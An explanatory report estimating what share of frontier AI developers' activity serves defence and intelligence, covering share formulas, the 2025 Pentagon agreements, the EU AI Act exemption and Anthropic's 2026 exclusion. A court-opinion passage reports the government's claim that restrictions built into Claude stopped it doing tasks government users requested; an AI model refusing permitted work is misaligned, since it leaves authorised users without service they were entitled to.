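# How Much Frontier AI Activity Serves Defence and Intelligence: Measuring the Share and How Fast It Could Grow

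## What counts as national-security activity, and how a share is calculated

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, do some of their work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. They sell these customers access to models, run models on government networks, send engineers to help, and sometimes prepare versions that nobody else can buy. No company or government publishes what share of frontier developers' total activity this work makes up. The share matters for regulation because some AI laws exempt national-security work, and these laws cover less of the industry as the share grows. Anyone estimating it needs contracts, accounts and announcements, and must also make a fair number of decisions about what to count, which can change the answer several-fold.

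### The buyers and the developers

The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Its in-house AI platform, GenAI.mil, serves civilian staff and contractors as well as soldiers, so much of what it buys is ordinary office help. The Pentagon includes the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, but not the Central Intelligence Agency, so adding a Pentagon total to an intelligence total can count the same dollar twice. Outsiders learn of intelligence agencies' purchases mainly through the press. For example, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet publicly released. The nuclear-weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia)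 come under the Department of Energy, so a search limited to Pentagon contracts misses them. They also do civilian science, so only some of their AI use is defence work.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, are the main American frontier developers. The Pentagon uses "frontier" more loosely. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a War Department press release of May 2026, applied the word to eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. They matter here mostly as intermediaries, meaning companies that sell the government a service containing another company's model. The software company Palantir is also an intermediary. According to Breaking Defense,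 Anthropic's Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. Some of what the government pays Palantir may therefore go to Anthropic, and the government's contract with Palantir may not show how much.

### The formula

An estimate can cover four quantities: revenue, computing power, staff and model versions. The formula is the same for each:

**share = national-security amount ÷ total amount**

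Both amounts must cover the same developer and period. The national-security amount covers everything the developer does for defence and intelligence bodies, whether the task is choosing targets or summarising travel rules.

Revenue is the simplest of the four measures to state. For computing power, the numerator is the number of chips, or hours of chip time, that serve defence and intelligence bodies. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. Staff is measured in working time, so an engineer who spends one day in five on a Pentagon project adds 0.2 of a person. For model versions, the numerator is the number of government-only models, which a developer has tuned, configured or released for government users and does not offer to the public.

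Computing power is harder to attribute to particular customers than most of the other measures, because a developer trains a general model once and then sells it to everybody. Suppose an invented company, Halden AI, spends 60% of its computing power on research and training and 40% on answering customers' requests, and defence and intelligence customers account for 2% of those requests, measured in chip time. If only requests are counted, these customers' share of all computing power is 0.8%. If research and training are also divided among customers in proportion to use, their share is 2%. Both answers are valid, but an estimate is hard to use if it doesn't state which method it follows.

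### Narrow and wide shares

Suppose Halden earns $10 billion in revenue in a year. Defence and intelligence bodies pay it $150 million directly, so the narrow share is 1.5%. A cloud company also resells Halden's model to the military and passes $250 million back to Halden, and a defence contractor pays Halden $100 million to build an analysis tool on the same model. The wide share includes these two amounts as well, which brings the total to $500 million, or 5% of revenue.

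The contractor charges the government $900 million for its tool. The wide share should include the $100 million rather than this sum, because most of the $900 million pays for the contractor's own engineers and never reaches Halden. Using the $900 million would wrongly give a wide share of 13%. Halden's staff share also excludes the contractor's engineers, but it includes Halden employees who support the contractor.

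The narrow share is usually easier to document, but it can be badly misleading when a developer sells mostly through intermediaries, because the military may still make heavy use of a model whose developer has no Pentagon contract.

### From ceiling to revenue

Announcements tend to lead with a contract's ceiling, the most the government can spend under it. The phrase "up to" usually signals a ceiling, as in the agreements worth up to $200 million each that four developers signed in July 2025. Several steps separate a ceiling from any figure in a company's accounts.

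The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) defines an obligation as "a binding agreement that will result in outlays, immediately or in the future". An outlay is, roughly, the payment that settles the obligation. An agency can legally take on an obligation only when it has the budgetary resources to cover it, while a ceiling can be set without any funding. Recognised revenue is what the company records as earned. Under ordinary accounting rules, a company records revenue as it delivers the service, which can be before or after the customer pays.

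Suppose one of Halden's direct contracts has a ceiling of $400 million over four years. At the end of the first year the figures might look like this:

| Measure | Amount | As a share of Halden's $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, all four years | $400 million | 4.0% |
| Obligation | $90 million | 0.9% |
| Payment | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Recognised revenue | $60 million | 0.6% |

Only the last row compares two figures of the same kind. Revenue is higher than payment because Halden has delivered $10 million of work that the government hasn't yet paid for. Spreading the ceiling evenly over four years lowers the share to 1%, which is still too high, and the government may never spend the rest of the ceiling.

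The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, whereas many companies report by calendar year. For a firm whose sales double in a year, this three-month mismatch can also distort the share significantly.

When a company is growing fast, its share also depends on which revenue figure is used as the denominator. Reported revenue is what a company earned over a completed period. Run-rate revenue scales up a recent period, often one month, to a full year. If Halden's sales rose steeply and reached $1.5 billion in December, its run-rate is $18 billion, although it earned $10 billion over the year. Dividing the year's $150 million of direct national-security revenue by $18 billion gives 0.8% instead of 1.5%, purely because the calculation mixes the two kinds of figure. If the denominator is a run-rate, the numerator must be one too, which here means December's national-security revenue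 times twelve.

### Impact Levels

Contracts and announcements often describe a deployment by its Impact Level, the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive the data in a cloud system may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, sets out four levels in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Level 2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, and level 5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including information in unclassified national-security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret, the middle of the three main US classification grades.

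The May 2026 agreements also mention a level 7, which Breaking Defense calls "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The guide does not include this level because DISA leaves work above Secret to other policies.

A level describes the data, not the purpose of the work, so it cannot determine what counts as national-security activity. GenAI.mil, for example, was unclassified when it launched but counts in full. The levels do help in measuring computing power and staff. DISA allows level 6 data only on clouds that are reserved for the Pentagon or the federal government and either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. A developer therefore cannot serve those users from its ordinary pool of chips, and someone has to set machines aside. Those machines count as capacity even when idle, so a share based on capacity can be quite different from one based on actual use.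 From level 4 upwards, administrators must be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", which limits who can do the work.

Clearance for a classification level does not show that anyone is using the model. The Pentagon announced its eight agreements without saying when the models would arrive on the classified networks or disclosing any payments.

### Bounds when the amount is secret

Part of the national-security amount is usually hidden. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet got through a lawsuit. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Even the readable parts are hard to price, because they include briefings, seminars and tabletop exercises alongside access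 to models.

The sensible response is a range. The lower bound counts only what the record proves, and the upper bound adds everything that the record fails to rule out:

**lower bound = proven national-security amount ÷ highest plausible total**

**upper bound = (proven amount + everything not shown to be civilian) ÷ lowest plausible total**

Suppose an outsider can document $110 million of work that Halden delivered to defence bodies during the year, and Halden's accounts show another $690 million from customers it does not describe. With a known total of $10 billion, the wide share lies between 1.1% and 8%. The true figure, 5%, falls within that range, but the outsider cannot determine it from the public record. If the total is only estimated at between $9 billion and $11 billion, the range widens to between 1.0% and 8.9%.

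An obligation can't count toward the lower bound for revenue, because the company may not have delivered the work yet. A contract ceiling is even weaker evidence of revenue. An agreement that discloses no money adds zero to this bound, though it may prove that some computing power or staff time is going to the military. Laboratory contracts with the Department of Energy can count toward the lower bound if they name weapons work. The other laboratory contracts belong only in the upper bound, unless they are clearly civilian.

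A range of 1% to 8% does not mean that the share is about 4.5%, the midpoint, unless there is a separate reason to think so.

### Why the four shares can move apart

A developer might give the military a model free or almost free, hoping to win contracts later. The military's share of the developer's revenue then stays at or near zero, while its share of computing power and staff time rises. Staff time is probably highest at the start, when engineers install the system and train people to use it, and may well fall just as use starts to grow quickly.

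The share of model versions changes in jumps. If Halden has nine public versions and adds one government-only version, the share rises from zero to 10% in a day, even if only a few hundred people ever use the new version. This makes it the crudest of the four measures. It also depends on whether a model with changed safety settings counts as a new version or only a new configuration.

A company's national-security share can fall while its military business grows, if its commercial business grows faster. If Halden's direct national-security revenue doubles to $300 million but its total revenue triples to $30 billion, the narrow share falls from 1.5% to 1%. Averaging the four shares into a single score would hide these changes.

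### The exemption in the EU AI Act

How much an exemption matters depends on what duties it removes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of those outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. An exemption from evaluation duties would therefore change little in those jurisdictions, which makes the EU the more informative case.

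Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of organisation involved. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other parts of Article 2 but not this paragraph.

So the exemption depends on purpose, as the European Commission stressed in guidelines of February 2025, whereas the shares above depend on who receives the work. Suppose Halden sells its ordinary chatbot to a European army. The money counts towards the national-security amount, but Halden must still meet the Act's requirements for the chatbot, because it also sells the product to banks and so the product is not exclusively military. The army's military use of the chatbot is still outside the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a law firm's copy of the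 relevant part of the Act's preamble, covers this case explicitly.

A private firm can also fall under the exemption. The European Commission gives the example of a private operator that runs live biometric identification, such as face recognition, for a national intelligence agency. An army's system loses the exemption if it is used for police or humanitarian work, even temporarily, and whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure it complies with the Act.

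Paragraph 3 exempts AI "systems", while the article's research exemptions, in paragraphs 6 and 8, cover both systems and models. The Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, and on a literal reading, having a military customer does not by itself release a frontier developer from them.

Courts may also read the exemption more narrowly than its text suggests. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou cites a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. EU rules can apply again when a state brings in private companies. Frontier developers are private companies, so a court that followed the ruling would narrow the exemption for their defence and intelligence work. Vogiatzoglou also argues that a supplier to both markets would have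 to build a compliant system and a separate non-compliant one, and might find the second unprofitable. That cost looks smaller for a developer that already maintains a government-only model for security reasons.

The number of government-only models is the closest of the four quantities to what paragraph 3 exempts for suppliers, provided the users are military or intelligence bodies and not, say, a tax office. Revenue is a poor guide to what is exempt, because if Halden's entire 5% came from ordinary subscriptions, the Act would still apply to every product it sold.

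## The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies: contract values against revenue

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed near-identical agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The money counts toward the narrow share because the Pentagon dealt directly with the developers. Public records provide a fairly firm upper limit on what these agreements could add to a developer's revenue, but much weaker evidence of what the Pentagon actually paid.

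The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which sets the Pentagon's AI standards, awarded all four contracts. It awarded OpenAI's in June 2025 and the other three on 14 July, when it presented all four as a single effort (CDAO, 2025).

### What the Pentagon bought

CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little prompting. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon didn't specify the missions. OpenAI's description, quoted in The Washington Times, covered mostly administrative uses: health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence.

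According to contract documents that The Intercept obtained, the companies agreed to broader work, building prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. All four agreements also have a two-way information-sharing clause. The Pentagon can give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans, report on how well their models perform and predict where the technology is going. They must also provide "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers their next models might bring. Google has some extra duties, including briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on responsible AI use.

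Much of this is time spent by engineers and policy staff, which may bring in little money even when it takes up a lot of senior people's attention. Revenue figures also leave out the advantage a developer gains in winning the next contract from having seen the Pentagon's test data and adoption plans.

The released papers also include later amendments, one of which extended OpenAI's agreement to classified networks in February 2026. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another, numbered P00003 and apparently the third modification of OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI and the Pentagon say this text was a draft. A government lawyer had confirmed it as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The papers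 are therefore good evidence of the kind of work the Pentagon wanted, but a single clause in an amendment may not be binding.

### The money committed at signing and since

The government committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a value of $200,000,000, which is the contract's ceiling, and an obligation of $1,999,998, or about 1% of that. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same amounts for each of Anthropic, Google and a firm called AIQ Phase LLC. The four obligations total just under $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

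AIQ Phase is very probably the entity through which xAI signed, although xAI's name does not appear in the July notice. The firm has a San Francisco address and fills the fourth place on the list. xAI announced its award the same day, as Axios reported in *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

The sources give different lengths for the agreements. Both notices give an estimated completion date of July 2026, which implies a term of about one year. That would be short for such a large sum. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted OpenAI's award with other big Pentagon IT contracts, which spread their headline value over several years and sometimes a decade. But Anthropic announced its award as a two-year agreement, and federal spending records support that. HigherGov, which republishes these records, lists a term from July 2025 to July 2027 for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*),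 Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*). OpenAI's agreement started with a one-year term, which the Pentagon later extended to June 2027.

Two years is therefore the better assumption for all four agreements. A one-year assumption is still useful because it doubles the quarterly amount, giving a more cautious upper limit.

OpenAI's record is the only one of the four with a 2026 update. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last modified on 31 March 2026, lists a total obligation of $1,999,999. The total rose by one dollar in nine months, during which the Pentagon added deliverables and extended the work to classified networks. The increase looks like a bookkeeping entry that went with the new end date.

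The Pentagon probably didn't get all the extra work for a dollar. It may have paid under a different agreement number or kept the payment out of public records, or OpenAI may have done some of the work at its own expense in the hope of later sales. The first explanation seems the most likely, since classified deployment is a different kind of work from prototyping, but the record doesn't show which is correct. The entries for the other three companies date from August 2025, so they provide no evidence about later payments.

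### Why spending records cover prototype agreements poorly

All four deals are "prototype other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the rules of a traditional contract. The Pentagon likes the format because, as The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* also notes, it gets new technology into use quickly. Outsiders can see less of these agreements, because a system designed around ordinary contracts records them incompletely.

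In OpenAI's entry, for example, the field for the agreement's potential value contains about $2 million, not $200 million. A search for awards above $10 million would miss all four agreements. The industry code is blank, so a search by industry would miss them too. A search for "xAI" fails because the data use the name AIQ Phase. The entry also places the work in Las Vegas, although its own description places it mainly in the Washington area.

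The Pentagon's daily notices give the ceiling but cover only large awards; the smallest in the June and July notices is worth $8 million. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber-operations command, signed a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists $3.5 million for it, all obligated. That is more than the Pentagon had committed to OpenAI under the $200 million agreement by March 2026.

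The government may not have better data either. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require their officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. The agencies agreed, which suggests they were not already doing so.

### OpenAI's share

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The figure comes from a person familiar with a call to investors, not from published accounts.

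Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million ceiling is $25 million a quarter:

**$25 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.25%**

The obligation of about $2 million, spread the same way, is $250,000 a quarter:

**$0.25 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.0025%**

The first result is a hundred times the second because the government had committed 1% of the ceiling. Neither is a measured share of revenue, because OpenAI is not known to have earned either amount.

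Adding the Cyber Command agreement raises the second result to about 0.011% of revenue. The agreement's $3.5 million comes to $875,000 a quarter, and the third quarter of 2026 falls entirely within its term, so the two obligations total $1.125 million for that quarter. The share is still tiny, but it is four and a half times the figure for the main agreement alone. The increase comes from one extra record, and there could easily be others.

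It is convenient to assume that spending was spread evenly, but prototype work may well start slowly and finish with a rush. If the Pentagon had spent the entire $200 million in that single quarter, the agreement would have accounted for 2% of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter. The share cannot be higher unless an amendment raised the ceiling. This is the most secure result in the calculation because it doesn't depend on what the redacted pages contain.

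The share changes little over a longer period. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, bringing the nine-month total to $22.4 billion. Three quarters of the ceiling is $75 million, or 0.33% of that revenue.

Run-rate revenue is riskier to use. In October 2026 the Financial Times cut its estimate of OpenAI's run-rate from about $68 billion to $50 billion after finding a miscalculation (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). If the contract ceiling is counted as $100 million a year, the share is 0.15% with the wrong figure and 0.2% with the corrected one. This difference matters far less than whether the share is calculated from the ceiling or from the amount obligated.

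### Anthropic's share, before and after a year of growth

Anthropic is the clearest case of a fixed contract becoming a smaller share of revenue. In October 2026 the company told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. That was reportedly 1,127% more than a year earlier, which implies about $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025.

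Other figures make the $1.4 billion plausible. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose by 1,206% to $33.2 billion, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. This implies revenue of about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. Revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, which leaves roughly $2 billion for the fourth quarter. If the third quarter brought in $1.4 billion, the first two averaged nearly $0.6 billion each, so the third-quarter figure fits between those and the fourth.

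The $200 million ceiling over two years works out to $25 million a quarter. That is about 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15% of its revenue in the same quarter a year later. The later figure is hypothetical, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic months before that quarter began. It is the share of revenue the agreement would have provided if it had continued at full value.

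This table repeats the calculation for both terms and both measures of money:

| Basis | OpenAI, Q3 2026 ($10 billion) | Anthropic, Q3 2025 ($1.4 billion) | Anthropic, Q3 2026, hypothetical ($16.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling over two years | 0.25% | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| Ceiling over one year | 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Obligation over two years | 0.0025% | 0.018% | 0.0015% |
| Obligation over one year | 0.005% | 0.036% | 0.003% |

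The one-year rows are somewhat artificial for 2026, since a one-year agreement from the summer of 2025 would have ended before the third quarter of 2026 or early in it. They do apply to Anthropic in 2025, where they give the highest share in the table, 3.6%. To reach that share, the Pentagon would have to spend fast enough to use up the whole ceiling within a year, and it had committed 1% of the ceiling at signing.

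To keep the earlier share of 1.8%, Anthropic would have needed about $300 million from the Pentagon in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending at that rate would have reached the contract's original ceiling in two months.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites customer figures from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. By the end of September 2026, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months, and about 250 had brought in at least $10 million. The original obligation works out at $1 million a year over two years, which would only just put the Pentagon in the $1 million group. The full ceiling works out at $100 million a year, which would put it well inside the group of 250.

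The same filing puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, slightly above the figure given to investors, but the difference barely changes the percentages. It also reports a run-rate of $81 billion at the end of October, which Anthropic calculates from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, each scaled up to a year. $100 million a year is 0.12% of that run-rate. The drop from 0.15% again reflects only Anthropic's growth, this time over a few weeks.

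The two companies' revenues are not strictly comparable because they count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic includes the sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI includes only its own share in some channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), another Chinese news report. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI could record $80. Anthropic's total is therefore larger than it would be under OpenAI's method, and the same direct contract makes up a smaller share of it. The public figures don't show by how much.

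Google and xAI had the same contract ceiling, but each belongs to a group with large businesses outside AI, so dividing $25 million by the group's total revenue would give a small and rather meaningless number.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 2% limit for OpenAI covers only one agreement, not all the company's defence and intelligence work. The largest omission may be the contracts that follow a successful prototype.

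The June 2025 notice includes an example of how this works, several entries above OpenAI's. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won a contract of up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. The Navy awarded it without competition, which the rules allow for work that follows a prototype agreement, and obligated $30 million immediately. A developer whose prototype the Pentagon likes could receive money the same way, through a new contract that would not appear in the original agreement's record.

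Google, OpenAI and xAI all reached further agreements in 2026 to put their models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* sets out limits on how the military may use its models but does not help in estimating revenue. SiliconANGLE (2026) observed that when the Pentagon announced its wider group of classified-network suppliers that May, it was unclear which products the deals covered. Published information does not rule out that these agreements lifted OpenAI's share to 1% in the third quarter of 2026, but its total national-security sales that quarter would have had to reach $100 million, four times the quarterly ceiling of the 2025 agreement.

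The contract values also exclude spending by other direct buyers. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the Pentagon and other national-security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026. Any payments from an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon would not appear under the CDAO agreement. Payments from the nuclear-weapons laboratories, where OpenAI was already deploying its models in June 2025, would not appear there either.

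A developer may sell to several offices even within the Pentagon. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-HC105025F0041* lists a cloud order that a Navy command placed with Google in August 2025, worth up to $6.8 million over more than three years. The entry describes the order as "enterprise cloud offerings", so some or all of the money may be unrelated to frontier models. The order therefore belongs in an upper bound for Google's AI work but not in a lower one.

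The calculation also leaves out sales through intermediaries, which would count towards the wide share. Microsoft won approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level months before OpenAI had its own Pentagon agreement, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). R&D World reported that Anthropic had been working with Palantir and Amazon Web Services since November 2024 to put Claude into secure government systems. The military may therefore have been paying for each company's models before it signed an agreement with that company.

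## Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work: what losing the customer revealed

Contract records miss some of what the military pays for Claude, such as sales through Palantir and the cloud companies. The US government cut Anthropic off at the end of February 2026, which offers another way to estimate the defence share. Economists call this a natural experiment, because an event outside the researcher's control removed one customer, and the changes that followed suggest how much depended on it. The exclusion also led Anthropic to describe its government business, first in court and then in the prospectus for its share sale.

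### The dispute and the courts

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. On 4 March the company received a letter designating it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds.

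The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the government's case. By this account, Anthropic refused to relax the limits already in its contract, and restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides then disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way overseas. These events left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

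Anthropic argued that the government was violating its First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for publicly supporting AI regulation. It also argued that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily and beyond its legal powers.

The Pentagon had relied on two designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. A federal district court in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation; AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the ruling to 27 August 2026. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. The panel put its ruling on hold, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*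 (Nolan, 2026).

### Which customers the exclusion removed

The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The law lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. Those two groups match the narrow share and much of the wide share. The president's order added civilian agencies, which belong in neither share.

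Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covers only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Under Anthropic's reading, a defence contractor could still use Claude in its other business. An aircraft maker, for example, could use it on an airliner but not on a fighter jet for the Pentagon.

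Contractors may not find the line so clear. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, criticised the appeals ruling for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors more uncertain. A cautious contractor could decide that dropping Claude entirely is cheaper than proving that none of its use involves a Pentagon project.

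Some companies had built Claude into their own products. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026), Figma, a design software company, told investors in May 2026 that it used Claude for AI features in products it sells to federal agencies, and that a ban could hurt those sales. Only part of what Figma pays Anthropic for this would count towards the wide share, because Figma's warning covered federal agencies generally.

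The removal was also incomplete. The military needed months to replace Claude on its systems, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos after the designation. Anthropic's revenue after February therefore isn't quite what it would be with no military customers.

### The sworn estimates of lost revenue

According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that "hundreds of millions" of dollars of 2026 revenue tied to Department of Defense work was at risk. He estimated that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions".

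The first estimate can be turned into a share. Taken literally, "hundreds of millions" means between $200 million and $900 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute broke out, was about $4.7 billion, or $18.9 billion scaled up to a year:

**$200 million ÷ $18.9 billion = 1.1%**

**$900 million ÷ $18.9 billion = 4.8%**

Anthropic then grew so fast that its actual 2026 revenue will be far higher. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total will be about $50 billion, and the same amounts will be 0.4% to 1.8% of it. The range of 1.1% to 4.8% is fairer because both of its figures date from the same period, while the lower range compares a forecast made in March with sales that Rao could not yet have known about.

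It is hard to say whether this share is narrow or wide. Rao referred to work "carried out for" the department, which could include work that reaches it through Palantir or other contractors. The size of his estimate suggests that it does. Spread over two years, Anthropic's $200 million agreement would have brought in at most $100 million a year. The Pentagon would have had to spend the full $200 million in 2026 for the agreement to reach even the bottom of Rao's range. He was very probably counting other sales, such as those through intermediaries or under contracts that Anthropic still hoped to win.

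If that is right, the 2025 agreement is a poor guide to Anthropic's military business. The amount obligated under the agreement puts the military share of Anthropic's revenue at 0.018% for the third quarter of 2025, but the actual share could be a hundred or more times higher.

### From hundreds of millions to billions

Rao's larger estimate includes customers who had no legal duty to leave. He adjusted it for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions (roughly, to treat them as a reason to stop using Claude altogether). This means multiplying the revenue from each customer by the chance of losing it, then adding up the results.

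The invented company Halden shows how the total can grow. This table adds three more invented groups of customers to its defence and intelligence sales:

| Customers | Revenue | Chance of losing it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence bodies, direct | $150 million | 100% | $150 million |
| The same bodies, through other companies | $350 million | 100% | $350 million |
| Civilian federal agencies | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
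| Defence contractors' other business | $1,500 million | 40% | $600 million |
| All other customers | $7,900 million | 10% | $790 million |
| Total | $10,000 million | | $1,990 million |

Halden expects to lose almost $2 billion, about 13 times its direct defence and intelligence sales. The largest part of that loss comes from customers with no connection to the military, and it depends on a guess about how likely Halden is to lose them. If the chance is 2% instead of 10%, the total falls to about $1.4 billion.

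So a loss of billions is compatible with a contract capped at $200 million, but it measures how much damage the government could do to the company. Using it as the numerator of a national-security share would be a mistake. Even $2 billion would be more than a tenth of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue, at least twice the share that Rao's own estimate for Pentagon work supports.

There was some reason to fear that other customers would pull back too. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were putting "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic. The dispute may also have brought in new users. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after the break, according to an article by Barbara Booth that LightSource reposted. Most people who download a free app pay nothing, so these downloads probably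 replaced little of the revenue at risk from large companies.

Anthropic also had good reason to estimate its losses high. It wanted the judge to block the designation quickly, and it cited the possible losses at a hearing the day after it sued, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. A US court will usually grant such early relief only if waiting would cause harm that a later victory could not repair. Rao told the court that the impact would be "almost impossible to reverse", a claim directly relevant to that test.

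Rao's figures are unlikely to be invented, because lying in a sworn statement carries penalties. But Rao was forecasting what "could" happen, and such forecasts are hard to prove false. The estimate for Pentagon work deserves more trust than the one for the whole business, because it depends much less on guessing how nervous customers would behave.

### What the prospectus adds

In October Anthropic was addressing potential investors, so it had reason to sound reassuring. But US securities law penalises companies that leave out important risks, so prospectuses tend to list everything that might go wrong.

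Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the president's order and the designation, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). "Material" means important enough to matter to a reasonable investor, and has no fixed dollar threshold. Nolan reported that Anthropic also warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings are routine, particularly for government contractors. So the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic had already lost a large amount.

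Neither Reuters's report nor Sacra's *Anthropic*, which summarises the version of the prospectus amended on 2 November, gives a figure for government sales. Sacra does report Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That share is above the range for Pentagon work implied by Rao's estimate.

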